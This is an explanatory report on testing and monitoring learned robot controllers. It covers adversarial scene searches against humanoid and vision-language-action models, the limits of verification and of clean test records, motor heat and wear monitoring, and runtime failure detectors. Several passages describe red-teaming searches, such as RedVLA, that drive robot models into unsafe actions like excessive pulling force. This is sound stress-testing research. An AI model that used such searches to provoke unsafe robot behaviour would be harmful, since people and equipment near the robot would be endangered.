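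Earlier work on simulated humanoids found the same problem. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) described policies trained to play games such as blocking a runner. An opponent trained for less than 3 per cent as long could reliably beat most of them by flailing on the ground, often without touching the victim. The flailing gave the victim unusual observations, and it responded with bad movements. When researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, it coped far better. Retraining made the victim robust to that opponent, but a new search found another that beat it by tripping it. Tripping is more like a real tackle, so the retraining had probably removed the stranger of the two weaknesses.

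A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety unless engineers repeat it with different starting points and goals. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search program that collects terrains on which simulated two-legged and four-legged robots fail in different ways, so that one easily found failure doesn't displace the others.

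### Searches on vision-language-action models

Tests of vision-language-action models usually vary the scene. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied 25 numbers describing the scene, including the positions of the objects, camera and lamp and the colour of the table. If the scene no longer matched the instruction, for example because a bowl had moved away from the plate it should be next to, a program moved the objects just enough to make it match again. Each search had 3,200 runs, four per scene.

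Three models succeeded in 96 to 98 per cent of runs on the standard scenes, but in only 28 to 77 per cent on scenes from the searches and from random variation. The researchers kept only scenes, including the random ones, in which the model had both failed and succeeded at least once in four attempts. The result therefore shows that changes which leave the task the same can make a nearly perfect model unreliable, but it does not show how often such changes occur in use.

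The results of a random test can also look reassuring or hopeless depending on the range of variation the tester chooses. When Zhao and colleagues drew the 25 numbers evenly from their whole permitted range, nearly all the scenes were too hard for one model, and there were none that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Scenes drawn close to the standard ones caused few failures in the two stronger models.

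Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, used a search that learns from its own results. It starts with scenes as different as possible from those already tried. Once it has seen both successes and failures, it trains a simple model to predict failures, and one version scores each candidate scene as

α × predicted probability of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

The weight α rises to 0.85 as the search proceeds. On a simple pick-up task, the success rate of GR00T N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, fell from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent under guided search. The model hadn't changed, so the drop measures how well the search picks hard scenes. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports failure rates above 88 per cent on every task across three models and 1,200 tests, and these rates also measure how well the search picks hard scenes.

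In most of these searches, a failure means an unfinished task, which may not harm the robot. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched instead for unsafe actions, with robot damage as one of four categories. Their program records the arm's usual path, places an object on or near it, and moves the object closer to the path for up to ten rounds, stopping if the unsafe action occurs. In one example, an open drawer blocked the one above it, and the arm kept pulling with a force of more than 100 newtons while hardly moving. In another, the arm struck the table more than three times while trying to pick up some cheese.

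Across six models, the search produced the targeted unsafe action in 64.9 to 95.5 per cent of runs. The average was 88.9 per cent in scenarios where harm builds up over time, which include these examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether such forces would break an arm. In their physical tests, a Franka arm picked up a knife and knocked over cups, so those tests don't confirm the robot-damage results either.

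The more capable models tended to do worse on safety. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5 per cent for the older OpenVLA, but it also performed the unsafe action in more runs, 90.5 per cent compared with 64.9 per cent. This is probably because a weak model often fails to reach the object at all. An engineer therefore can't assume that a new version with a higher success rate is safer for the robot. Scenes that Zhang and colleagues had refined against one model also caused more unsafe actions in others, so the scenes can be reused.

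### What a mathematical proof can cover

Failures may still exist even if a search finds none. With formal verification, engineers try to prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. For a walking policy, they might try to prove that every joint target stays within half a radian of the joint's current angle whenever the tilt reading is between −3 and 3 degrees and all joint angles are within their normal range.

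*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why it is hard to check that no input makes a network break a rule. The networks it studies consist of units that either pass on a number or output zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula and the check is easy. But *n* units have 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn a logic problem already known to be that hard into a question about a network. A computer can quickly confirm that a given input breaks the rule, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or rule one out, in every case.

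This result covers the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to check because a program can rule out large groups of patterns at once. Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 units and five inputs. One was that a network never reports the way as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later programs can check some image-recognition networks with millions of adjustable numbers, though usually only for small changes to one image at a time.

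A proof that a robot stays upright has to cover the robot's physics as well as the network, and follow their interaction over many steps, because every joint target can be within limits while the robot slowly tips over. Published proofs of this kind cover much smaller systems than a humanoid. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves stability for learned controllers of a simulated pendulum and a drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables, while a humanoid with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and speeds alone. If a proof had to divide each variable into ten ranges, the drone would need a million cases and the humanoid 10⁵⁸. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for a full humanoid's walking policy, let alone for a vision-language-action model with billions of adjustable numbers.

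Even a complete proof would apply only to the robot described in the equations. A proof that assumed Hitomi had the correct thruster table would have been valid, but it would not have applied to the actual spacecraft, which flew with the wrong one. Verification is most useful for small, fixed parts of the software, where the equations are simple and engineers can check that the physical robot matches them.

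### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a robot fails in each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance that it completes *N* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

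*p* ≈ 3/*N*

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 clean runs. The table gives the consequences for 1,000 robots that each do 50 tasks a day, which is 50,000 tasks a day in total.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
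| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.5 |

Even in the last row, the fleet could have a failure every two days. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/*N* is an upper limit. But a team that knows only that its robot completed 300 runs without a failure can't tell a fleet that never fails from one that fails 500 times a day.

At three minutes a run, ten physical robots would need about two months of testing around the clock to complete 300,000 runs. A limited release doesn't help much. Ten robots doing 50 tasks a day would take 600 days to complete that many tasks, and at a failure rate of one in 100,000 they would work for 200 days on average before the first failure. The full fleet would have its first failure within about two days of launch.

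A single failure in *N* runs raises the limit to about 4.7/*N*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 runs. If the team then retrains the policy, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the 300, because they tested a different policy. Teams that update their software every week may never collect enough runs on one version to show a low failure rate.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a robot does 30 runs in each of ten buildings, and whether it fails depends entirely on the building, perhaps because some have glass doors. The 300 runs then provide only ten independent tests, and up to 26 per cent of buildings could still cause a failure.

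The runs also have to resemble the robot's actual work. Simulators can supply 300,000 runs, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulated robot. Shi and colleagues' simple policy survived 1,000 standard trials, which would put its failure rate below about 0.3 per cent for pushes of those kinds, but it fell every time the adversary chose the pushes. Engineers therefore need both random runs, to estimate how often the robot fails, and searches, to learn how it can fail.

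### Policies that pass the same test but behave differently

Even a well-designed test may not distinguish a safe policy from a dangerous one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used to start training. Models in a set scored almost equally well on ordinary test data but could differ much more on data from changed conditions. For example, the performance of eye-scan models varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Several solutions fit the training data equally well, and chance determined which one a model learned.

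The research covered images, language and medicine rather than robots, but nothing in the explanation is specific to those fields. Two walking policies, one relying on the robot's ankles and the other on its hips, could cross a laboratory floor equally well but behave very differently on ice.

The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with robot arms. They retrained OpenVLA-OFT twice, once on successful runs from random scenes and once on successful runs from their search. The first version scored 94.8 per cent on the standard tasks and the second 93.8 per cent, which is no real difference over 500 runs. On hard scenes from another search, they scored 52.5 and 75.8 per cent. The versions differed in their training data and not only by chance, so this isn't a strict test of underspecification. But anyone choosing between them by their standard scores would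 have had no reason to prefer the one that did better on the hard scenes.

A team can look for this problem by training the same policy several times with different random seeds and comparing the copies under hard conditions. If the copies behave very differently, the ordinary test can't show how a given copy will behave in those conditions, and the team should test the exact copy it will release.

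### Keeping the robot within tested conditions

One reply is that tests don't have to cover every condition, because a robot's behaviour in untested conditions doesn't matter if it never works in them. Factories have long relied on this idea. A robot arm behind a fence handles the same part thousands of times a day, so the tests and the work are nearly identical, and 300,000 runs may be feasible.

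For learned robots, it is hard to decide what counts as a tested condition. The three models that Zhao and colleagues tested did well on the standard scenes, so an owner who kept the lamp, camera and table unchanged might avoid many of the failures. That is feasible in a factory but not in a home. Even if each of the 25 numbers could take only two values, there would be more than 33 million scenes, and testing the limits of each number separately would miss nearly all of them.

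Keeping the robot in familiar places isn't enough either. The robot running the competition policy fell on a flat floor when it received false readings about as large as those on an ordinary walk, but in a new sequence. A rule confining the robot to flat floors and normal speeds would not have prevented that fall.

Confinement therefore doesn't reduce the number of clean runs a team needs. It mainly makes those runs more relevant, because the robot then works in conditions closer to those in the test. It can also limit the harm from undiscovered failures, for example by keeping the robot slow or away from stairs.

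The limits also have to hold while the robot is working. A robot can leave the tested conditions without going anywhere new if a floor gets wet, somebody moves a lamp, or a knee motor wears. Something similar happened to the Waymo in Atlanta when the streets flooded. A robot that depends on staying within tested conditions needs a way to detect during operation that it has left them.

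## Monitoring heat, torque and wear during operation

Even when its surroundings stay the same, a robot can also leave the conditions it was tested in because its motors heat up and its parts wear. A runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot during operation and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, can track heat and wear, often with sensors the robot already has.

### Damage that the policy can't sense

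An electric motor loses energy mainly as heat in its windings, and this heat grows with the square of the torque:

heat per second = *k* × torque²

Doubling a motor's torque quadruples the heat it produces. A motor also heats up while holding a loaded arm still. Its temperature depends on the heat it has produced and lost over many minutes, and the wear on its gears depends on every load they have carried since they were new.

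A typical walking policy's inputs cover only a fraction of a second and don't include motor temperature. Suppose two identical robots are in the middle of the same stride, one with a knee motor at 40 °C and the other at 85 °C. Both policies receive the same inputs and issue the same commands, although the second robot is about to shut down.

### The GMO robot in Beijing

The Japanese company GMO Internet Group entered a Unitree G1 in the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026. The team's report, *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026), describes heat as the main limit on the robot's speed. Before the team addressed the overheating, the firmware (the manufacturer's built-in software) stopped the overheated motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell.

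The firmware's stop protected the motors but put the rest of the robot at risk, because a running humanoid can't stay up without power in its legs. If the fall did any damage, which the team doesn't report, the stop would count as a self-destructive decision, because the firmware issued it and a mechanically sound robot would have fallen too. A monitor for a legged robot therefore has to act before the motors' own protection does.

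The team penalised torque in training, added metal plates to carry heat away from the hip, knee and ankle motors, and wrote a speed limiter. The limiter reads the temperature of the transistors that switch the current to each motor, and uses the hottest:

- At 120 °C, it starts lowering the robot's maximum speed towards 2 metres per second, over four seconds.
- At 127 °C, it commands a stop.
- At 130 °C, the firmware cuts the motors.

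The limiter raises the maximum speed again only when the temperature has fallen to 90 °C. With a single threshold, the robot could repeatedly speed up and slow down around 120 °C.

In the 100-metre race, the temperature rose from 52 to 120 °C in 22.1 seconds:

(120 − 52) / 22.1 ≈ 3.1 °C per second

At that average rate, the temperature would rise the 10 °C between the limiter's first action and the firmware cutoff in about three seconds, and the 3 °C after the stop command in about one. The limiter takes four seconds to bring the maximum speed down, so it can only work if slowing down reduces the heating almost at once.

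The race log suggests it did. The highest reading was 123 °C, but another two seconds of heating at the average rate would have brought the temperature to about 127 °C. However, a hot part loses heat faster than a cool one, so the rise may have been levelling off anyway. The team couldn't risk many falls and didn't test its three measures separately, so it's unclear how much each helped.

In the 1,500 metres, the team held the maximum speed at 4 metres per second instead of 5.6. The temperature rose from 53 to 119 °C in 460.6 seconds, or about 0.14 °C per second, and never reached the limiter's trigger. At that rate, the same 10 °C would last about 70 seconds. (In the 400 metres, where the robot fell in the semifinal for reasons the team couldn't establish, the first-round peak was 106 °C.) The lead time, which is the time between an alarm and the damage it warns of, is

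lead time = (cutoff temperature − alarm temperature) / heating rate

The same threshold therefore gave over 20 times as much warning in the long race as in the sprint. An engineer should choose the alarm temperature based on the fastest rate at which the robot can heat up and the time it needs to slow down. GMO's path-tracking software lowers the target speed by at most 1 metre per second every second, so a stop from 5.6 metres per second takes 5.6 seconds. At 3.1 °C per second, the temperature would rise by 17 °C in that time, which puts the alarm at about 113 °C. This is cautious because a robot produces less heat as it slows, but the margin allows for heat that has not yet reached the sensor.

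Temperature limits for one robot don't apply to another. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when a motor sensor reads about 86 °C, while the G1's limit is 130 °C, measured at its transistors. Because the temperatures are measured in different parts, the higher limit doesn't show that the G1 tolerates more heat.

### Which motor overheats first

GMO's robot ran hottest at the hip-pitch joints, which swing the legs forwards and backwards. Other teams using the G1 had trouble with different joints. In *Brace Yourself*, Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues (2026) had the robot push against a surface with one hand while leaning on the other. In early tests, a shoulder motor was consistently the first arm motor to approach its heat limit, so they penalised torque in training. They also point to work from 2014 that lowered each joint's torque limit as its estimated temperature rose.

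In *FALCON*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for humanoids that carry, pull and push things, and kept the simulated forces within the joints' torque limits. On a physical G1, the wrist motors heated up so quickly that the robot had difficulty carrying more than 2 kilograms per arm. The same policy carried more than 3 kilograms per arm in a simulator that enforced the torque limits but didn't model heat.

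A motor can overheat while staying within its torque limit, because heat builds up the longer the torque lasts. Heating rises with the square of torque, so if the wrist torque is proportional to the load, 3 kilograms produce 2.25 times as much heat as 2 kilograms, even though both loads may be within the limit. Pulling a cart caused less trouble because it needed only short bursts of force. The paper gives no temperatures or times for the wrists, so it doesn't show how long the robot could have carried the heavier load. A simulation would not have revealed the problem unless it included motor temperature as well as torque.

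*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to complete a 2.8-kilometre outdoor course in Tsukuba, Japan, with a version of the Go2 that has wheels for feet. The robot's hips were its weak point. With the manufacturer's controller, the rear left hip motor reached 86 °C after 1.4 kilometres and the robot shut down. A second attempt the next day ended after 26 minutes.

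The robot's posture appears to have been the cause. On straight stretches its legs gradually spread outwards, and the hip motors had to produce more and more torque. The wheels can't steer, and the tyres gripped the ground too firmly for the hips to pull the legs back in. The manufacturer hasn't published how its controller works, so it isn't known whether a learned policy was at fault. However, a policy that the team had trained for rough ground also concentrated heat in particular joints.

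The team then trained a policy for flat ground that lifts the feet regularly, which lets the legs return to their normal position. In a test at 1 metre per second in air of about 28 °C, the manufacturer's controller shut down after 34 minutes with the hottest motor at 84 °C. With the foot-lifting policy, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C. These are the average squared torques per motor, in N²m²:

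| Controller | Hip | Thigh | Calf | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 20.5 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 40.3 |
| Foot-lifting policy | 7.8 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 46.3 |

The total rose by about 15 per cent, so a monitor that tracked only the total would have rated the safer policy as more dangerous. The thigh motors worked nearly as hard under the new policy as the hip motors had under the old one, yet they stayed much cooler. Matsuzawa and colleagues suggest that the hip motors ran hotter because they sit inside the body, where they lose heat less easily. A monitor therefore needs a reading for every motor, and a torque that is safe for one motor may overheat another.

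In December, the robot completed the course six times without overheating, and no motor went above 68 °C. The air was only 7 to 13 °C, compared with 25 to 27 °C during the failed attempts in October, so the test at 28 °C is better evidence that the policy helped. During one of the December runs, the robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's. The motors kept pushing until the robots separated, and the logged temperature rose sharply. This is the blocked-limb failure from the controller tests.

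### Predicting the final temperature

A fixed limit raises no alarm until the motor is nearly too hot, but the outcome is often predictable much earlier. In the simplest model, a motor loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air. If it keeps producing *P* watts of heat, its temperature approaches

*T*_end = *T*_air + *R* × *P*

where *R* is the number of degrees by which each watt eventually warms the motor. From a starting temperature *T*₀, the temperature after time *t* is

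*T*(*t*) = *T*_end − (*T*_end − *T*₀) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* sets how quickly the motor warms up. Suppose *τ* is 20 minutes, the motor starts at 25 °C, the cutoff is 86 °C and the present way of walking would eventually bring the motor to 120 °C. After one minute, the motor is at only 30 °C. It reaches 76 °C after about 15 minutes and the cutoff after about 20 and a half, so a fixed alarm at 76 °C gives five minutes' warning. A monitor that calculates *T*_end from the torque could raise an alarm in the first minute or two.

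Prediction can also prevent false alarms. If the robot walks in a way that heats the motor to 80 °C and no further, the fixed alarm still sounds after about 52 minutes, although the motor would never reach the cutoff.

A real robot needs a more detailed model, because heat flows between neighbouring motors and the body. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, modelled the Go2 as 13 connected parts, one for each of its 12 motors and one for the body. They fitted the model to two runs of more than four hours each on a single robot. The model predicted motor temperatures with an average error of less than 1 °C on runs they hadn't used for fitting, which included a second robot and payloads of up to 10 kilograms.

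The model also quantifies the problem of slow damage in training. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in a 20-second run, but raises its predicted final temperature by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalised the predicted final temperatures in training, and the policy didn't need to sense temperature. A robot carrying a 5-kilogram payload overheated after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned policy. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes in a room 4 °C warmer, until the battery ran down.

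The temperature predictions were used to train a policy and were not tested as an alarm. A monitor could make the same calculation, which takes microseconds and needs only torque, joint speeds, the robot's speed and the air temperature. But the prediction assumes the robot keeps moving in the same way. On the Go2-W, hip torque increased during the run, so a prediction from the first few minutes would have been too low. The monitor therefore has to keep updating its prediction. It should also compare predicted temperatures with measured ones, because a motor that runs hotter than expected for its torque may have a worn bearing or poor cooling.

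Another option is to include motor temperatures in the policy's inputs. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Unitree A1, trained with a penalty for overheating. The policy kept the motors below their temperature limit while the robot carried 3 kilograms, but the robot walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, which made steep slopes and stairs harder.

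To avoid this, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, left the ordinary walking policy unchanged and trained a second policy to correct it. Only the second policy receives the motor temperatures, and the penalty for further heating is close to zero until a motor is hot. With both policies, an A1 carrying 3 kilograms walked for more than 13 minutes across several kinds of terrain, compared with about five minutes with the ordinary policy alone. A policy like this should make heat alarms rarer, but the robot still needs a separate monitor because the policy could respond badly to a false temperature reading.

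### Estimating wear

Robots have temperature sensors but usually nothing that measures wear directly. One way to estimate it is to add up the loads on each joint. A student project for a Stanford course in 2026 did this for a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors. At every step, each joint's fatigue score increased as follows:

new score = old score + |command| + 0.1 × contact force

When a joint's score passed 30, the joint permanently lost half its torque in runs with mild damage and 90 per cent in runs with severe damage. Ankles take the force of the ground, so they passed the threshold after about 38 simulation steps on average, compared with about 59 for the hips.

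The formula has the right structure for a monitor, but its numbers don't describe a real joint. The student chose the threshold so that the damage would occur before the robot reached its goal, whereas real wear can take months. The formula also counts ten light loads the same as one load ten times as heavy, but metal fatigue usually grows much faster than the load. If it grows with the fifth power, one load ten times as heavy does as much damage as 100,000 light ones. An engineer would need to measure how the joint fails, keep the score when the robot is switched off, and reset it when someone replaces the part.

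A second method compares what the software commanded with how the joint moved. If a weakened motor produces only half the intended torque, the joint lags behind its target. A monitor can predict each joint's next angle from the command, subtract the angle it measures, and raise an alarm if the difference stays large.

In the student project, a neural network learned to make this comparison. It condensed the last 16 pairs of sensor readings and commands into 32 numbers, which the policy used alongside the current readings. Its input did not include information about which joints were damaged. With severe damage, the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 runs, compared with 70 with a policy that received only the current readings.

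The student then tested whether the 32 numbers contained information about the damage. A simple classifier used them to distinguish healthy, mildly damaged and severely damaged robots with 75.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.0 per cent from a single set of readings. It also classified individual joints as damaged or undamaged with 95.5 per cent accuracy.

The last figure probably overstates how well the network recognised which joints were damaged. The ankles tended to fail first and the hips later, so the classifier could have predicted many of the damaged joints from how far the run had progressed. Recent history didn't improve detection of whether the robot was damaged at all, with accuracy at 86.7 per cent both with and without it. A monitor that is wrong about 13 per cent of the time would raise far too many alarms unless it combined many readings. The project didn't measure a false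 alarm rate. It was also student work on one simulated body, in which damage meant only a loss of torque, while real joints also loosen and stick. The method is worth trying on a physical robot, but the project doesn't show that it would work on one.

A heavy load, a soft floor or heat can also make a joint lag. A hot motor may produce less torque from the same current, which Inami and colleagues allowed for in training by assuming an average loss of 28 per cent at full heating, though they hadn't measured this figure. A monitor could therefore wrongly flag a hot motor as worn, but a hot motor recovers when it cools. To check for wear, engineers can have the robot repeat the same slow movements on a stand every morning, before it warms up, and see whether any joint's error grows from week to week.

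### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | When it can raise an alarm | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A sensor and a threshold | Seconds or minutes before the cutoff, depending on the heating rate | Raises an alarm although the temperature would have levelled off below the cutoff |
| Predictive limit | A heat model fitted to the robot | Often many minutes before the cutoff | Underestimates the danger if the load increases later |
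| Learned damage estimate | Recent commands and movements, and training on damaged joints | After a joint has weakened | Mistakes a hot motor or a heavy load for damage |

Every robot should have the fixed limit, because it needs no model and still works when a prediction is wrong. A predictive limit is worth the extra work for long jobs and heavy loads, where it can warn the operator before the robot is far from help. Learned damage estimates are not yet reliable enough to be used for stopping a robot, but they could help engineers decide which joints to inspect.

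None of these methods can prevent damage from a single hard impact. When a robot lands badly, the force on its knee can peak and fade within a few hundredths of a second, so the motor's temperature hardly changes. A predictive limit uses average torque, which Ségas and colleagues calculated over about a second, so a brief peak has little effect on it. A learned damage estimate responds only after something has broken. In the student project, the network's 32 numbers shifted within five to ten steps of the first joint failure. A fatigue score that includes contact force would register the impact, but too late to prevent the damage.

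An accelerometer can record a hard landing so that somebody inspects the leg before the robot works again, but to prevent the damage, the robot has to change its movement before it lands. A robot that steps off a half-metre ledge falls for about 0.3 seconds. That is enough time for roughly 16 commands at 50 a second, but they can only soften the landing. To keep the robot on the ledge, a monitor has to detect the bad decision before the robot steps off.

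## Monitoring the controller's decisions during operation

A monitor can stop a bad decision in time only if it examines the information the controller is acting on or the movement it is about to command. Most of these monitors compute a score repeatedly during a run. The score should stay low while the run goes well and rise when failure is near, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The designs differ mainly in what the score measures. Researchers tested the monitors described below on robot arms, some mounted on mobile bases, doing jobs such as stacking plates or pushing a chair.

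### Unfamiliar observations

One approach is to measure how much the robot's current observations differ from those in successful runs. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) estimates how probable an observation would be in a successful run and gives improbable ones a high score. FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random settings and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers, but only on observations from successful runs. Its error is larger for unfamiliar observations, so the error can serve as the score. FIPER combines this score with a measure of how much the plans vary when the policy samples several for the same moment.

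A robot can succeed despite unfamiliar observations. Agia had two simulated robots close boxes of sizes that the demonstrations hadn't covered, and they succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with familiar ones caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found a similar weakness when they re-tested earlier monitors on a simulated arm. They measured the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Image-based versions of FAIL-Detect and FIPER reached 0.88 and 0.87 on tasks they had trained on, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on new tasks.

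The warning can also come too late, because a mug may look out of place only after the arm has dropped it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of FIPER on the OpenVLA model in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The detector caught about 51 of 75 failures with a false alarm rate of about 7 per cent, but on average the alarm came almost half a run after the failure had begun.

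### Plans that contradict each other

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, has two parts. The first, STAC, checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan, regardless of whether the scene is familiar. Suppose a policy plans the next 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same eight moments, so they should roughly match if the policy is working normally.

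Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because a policy may have two good ways round an obstacle and pick between them at random. STAC therefore draws many plans each time and measures the distance *D* between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run:

score = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ

A sum rises both when a policy wavers slightly throughout a run and when it suddenly changes course. On the unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99 per cent of failures and raised a false alarm in 7 per cent of successful runs.

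STAC requires plans that overlap. Many walking policies output only the next set of joint targets, so there is nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues couldn't apply STAC to OpenVLA for the same reason.

STAC has also done much worse in other researchers' tests. Liu and colleagues tried it on π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It caught 94 per cent of failures, but their figures imply that it also raised an alarm in about 78 per cent of successful runs. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it did slightly worse than random guessing. Agia had tested it on policies that were each trained for a single task. These models handle many tasks, and perhaps their plans vary more even when nothing is wrong. Researchers comparing a rival method with their own may also fail to find its best settings.

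### Policies that are confidently wrong

A consistency check can't detect a bad plan if the policy keeps producing it. Engineers call such a policy confidently wrong, although "confident" here means only that its successive plans agree. The simulated arm that kept pulling at a blocked drawer may have been an example. If it planned the same pull every time, each distance *D* would have been close to zero.

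Agia tested STAC under conditions that mostly produced failures of this kind, in which the robots stalled, drifted away or put things in the wrong place. STAC detected only 44 per cent of them.

Sentinel's second part is meant to catch the rest. It sends the video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judges whether the robot is still making progress. With both parts running, Sentinel caught 93 per cent of these failures, and the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video in the box-closing tests, it judged every successful run a failure.

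Agia also tested Sentinel on a physical robot pushing a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC detected eight of the failures and the video model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm.

The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this is acceptable because a robot that is merely stuck needs no urgent help. That is reasonable if the only loss is an unfinished task. But a robot can also misjudge a staircase with high confidence, and at half a metre per second it would travel seven metres before the answer arrived.

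GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a smaller model running next to the robot is faster. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model this way, and it took 2.3 seconds per judgement. That is still longer than a fall takes, and the model was less accurate than their own monitor, which took a thousandth of a second.

### Signals inside the policy's network

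Park and colleagues' monitor is fast because it reuses numbers the policy already computes. A neural network produces thousands of intermediate values, called activations, as it turns a camera image into a motor command. A small second network can learn which patterns of activations tend to precede failure.

SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) learns the warning signs of failure from successful and failed runs. But failed runs usually start well. If an arm picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, labelling the whole run as a failure teaches the monitor to treat the correct grasp as a warning sign.

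Hide-and-Seek, the monitor by Park and colleagues, avoids this without anyone marking the moment of the mistake. Its training pushes the scores towards

highest score in a failed run ≥ highest score in a successful run + *m*

where *m* is a fixed margin. This requires a high score somewhere in the failed run but doesn't specify where. A second rule finds the sharpest jump in the score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. In simulation, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was about 19 percentage points higher than when the same kind of network learned from labels on every step.

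Park and colleagues also tested it on a physical UFactory xArm 6 arm, which put cubes in containers and toy food in bowls. The policy succeeded in 200 runs and failed in 120, and nobody provoked the failures. On the runs held back for testing, balanced accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.97. At 0.91, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to about 17 per cent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use activations in a simpler way, and need only successful runs for training. Their progress probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The score is

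estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

where *t* is the time so far and *μ* is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 15. If the probe estimates that 60 per cent remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

This can catch a confidently wrong policy, because a stuck robot falls behind schedule even if its plans are steady. But as long as the estimate doesn't exceed 1, the score can't exceed *t*/*μ*, so with a threshold of 0.3 the monitor can't raise an alarm in the first 30 per cent of the usual time. It would be no help with a robot that steps off a ledge in its first second. In 600 simulated runs, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the probe had caught no failures a quarter of the way through, 19 per cent by the halfway point and 64 per cent by the end. A robot that flails and finishes early gets a negative score,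 which looks better than normal.

A probe that reads the policy's own network also depends on how that network represents the scene. The probe scored 0.26, worse than chance, at recognising failures when a physical Franka arm poured coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill takes up so little of the image that the activations hardly change. However, the probe scored 0.84 on pouring when they left that task out of its training. With only 20 runs per task, neither figure is reliable.

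### Predicting the result of the next movement

Sometimes the scene looks normal and only the planned movement is wrong. ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, is designed for these cases. It works in three steps:

1. One network condenses the camera images into a short list of numbers and converts these into a risk between 0 and 1.
2. A second network takes the same list, together with the movements the policy has just planned, and predicts what the list will be after the robot has carried them out.
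3. The first network's conversion turns the predicted list into a predicted risk.

ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk passes its threshold. In one simulated run, a gripper turned too far while grasping. The risk computed from the images stayed below its threshold, but the predicted risk passed its own.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the prediction depends on the planned movement by replacing the plan with one from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so ReAP gets some of its information from the plan itself and doesn't need the policy to show uncertainty. This makes it a promising way to detect failures when a policy is confidently wrong, though Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many such failures it catches.

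ReAP has to learn to recognize failure from examples. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.68 on three tasks that were not in its training. A robot that has never broken anything in training would give it no examples of breakage.

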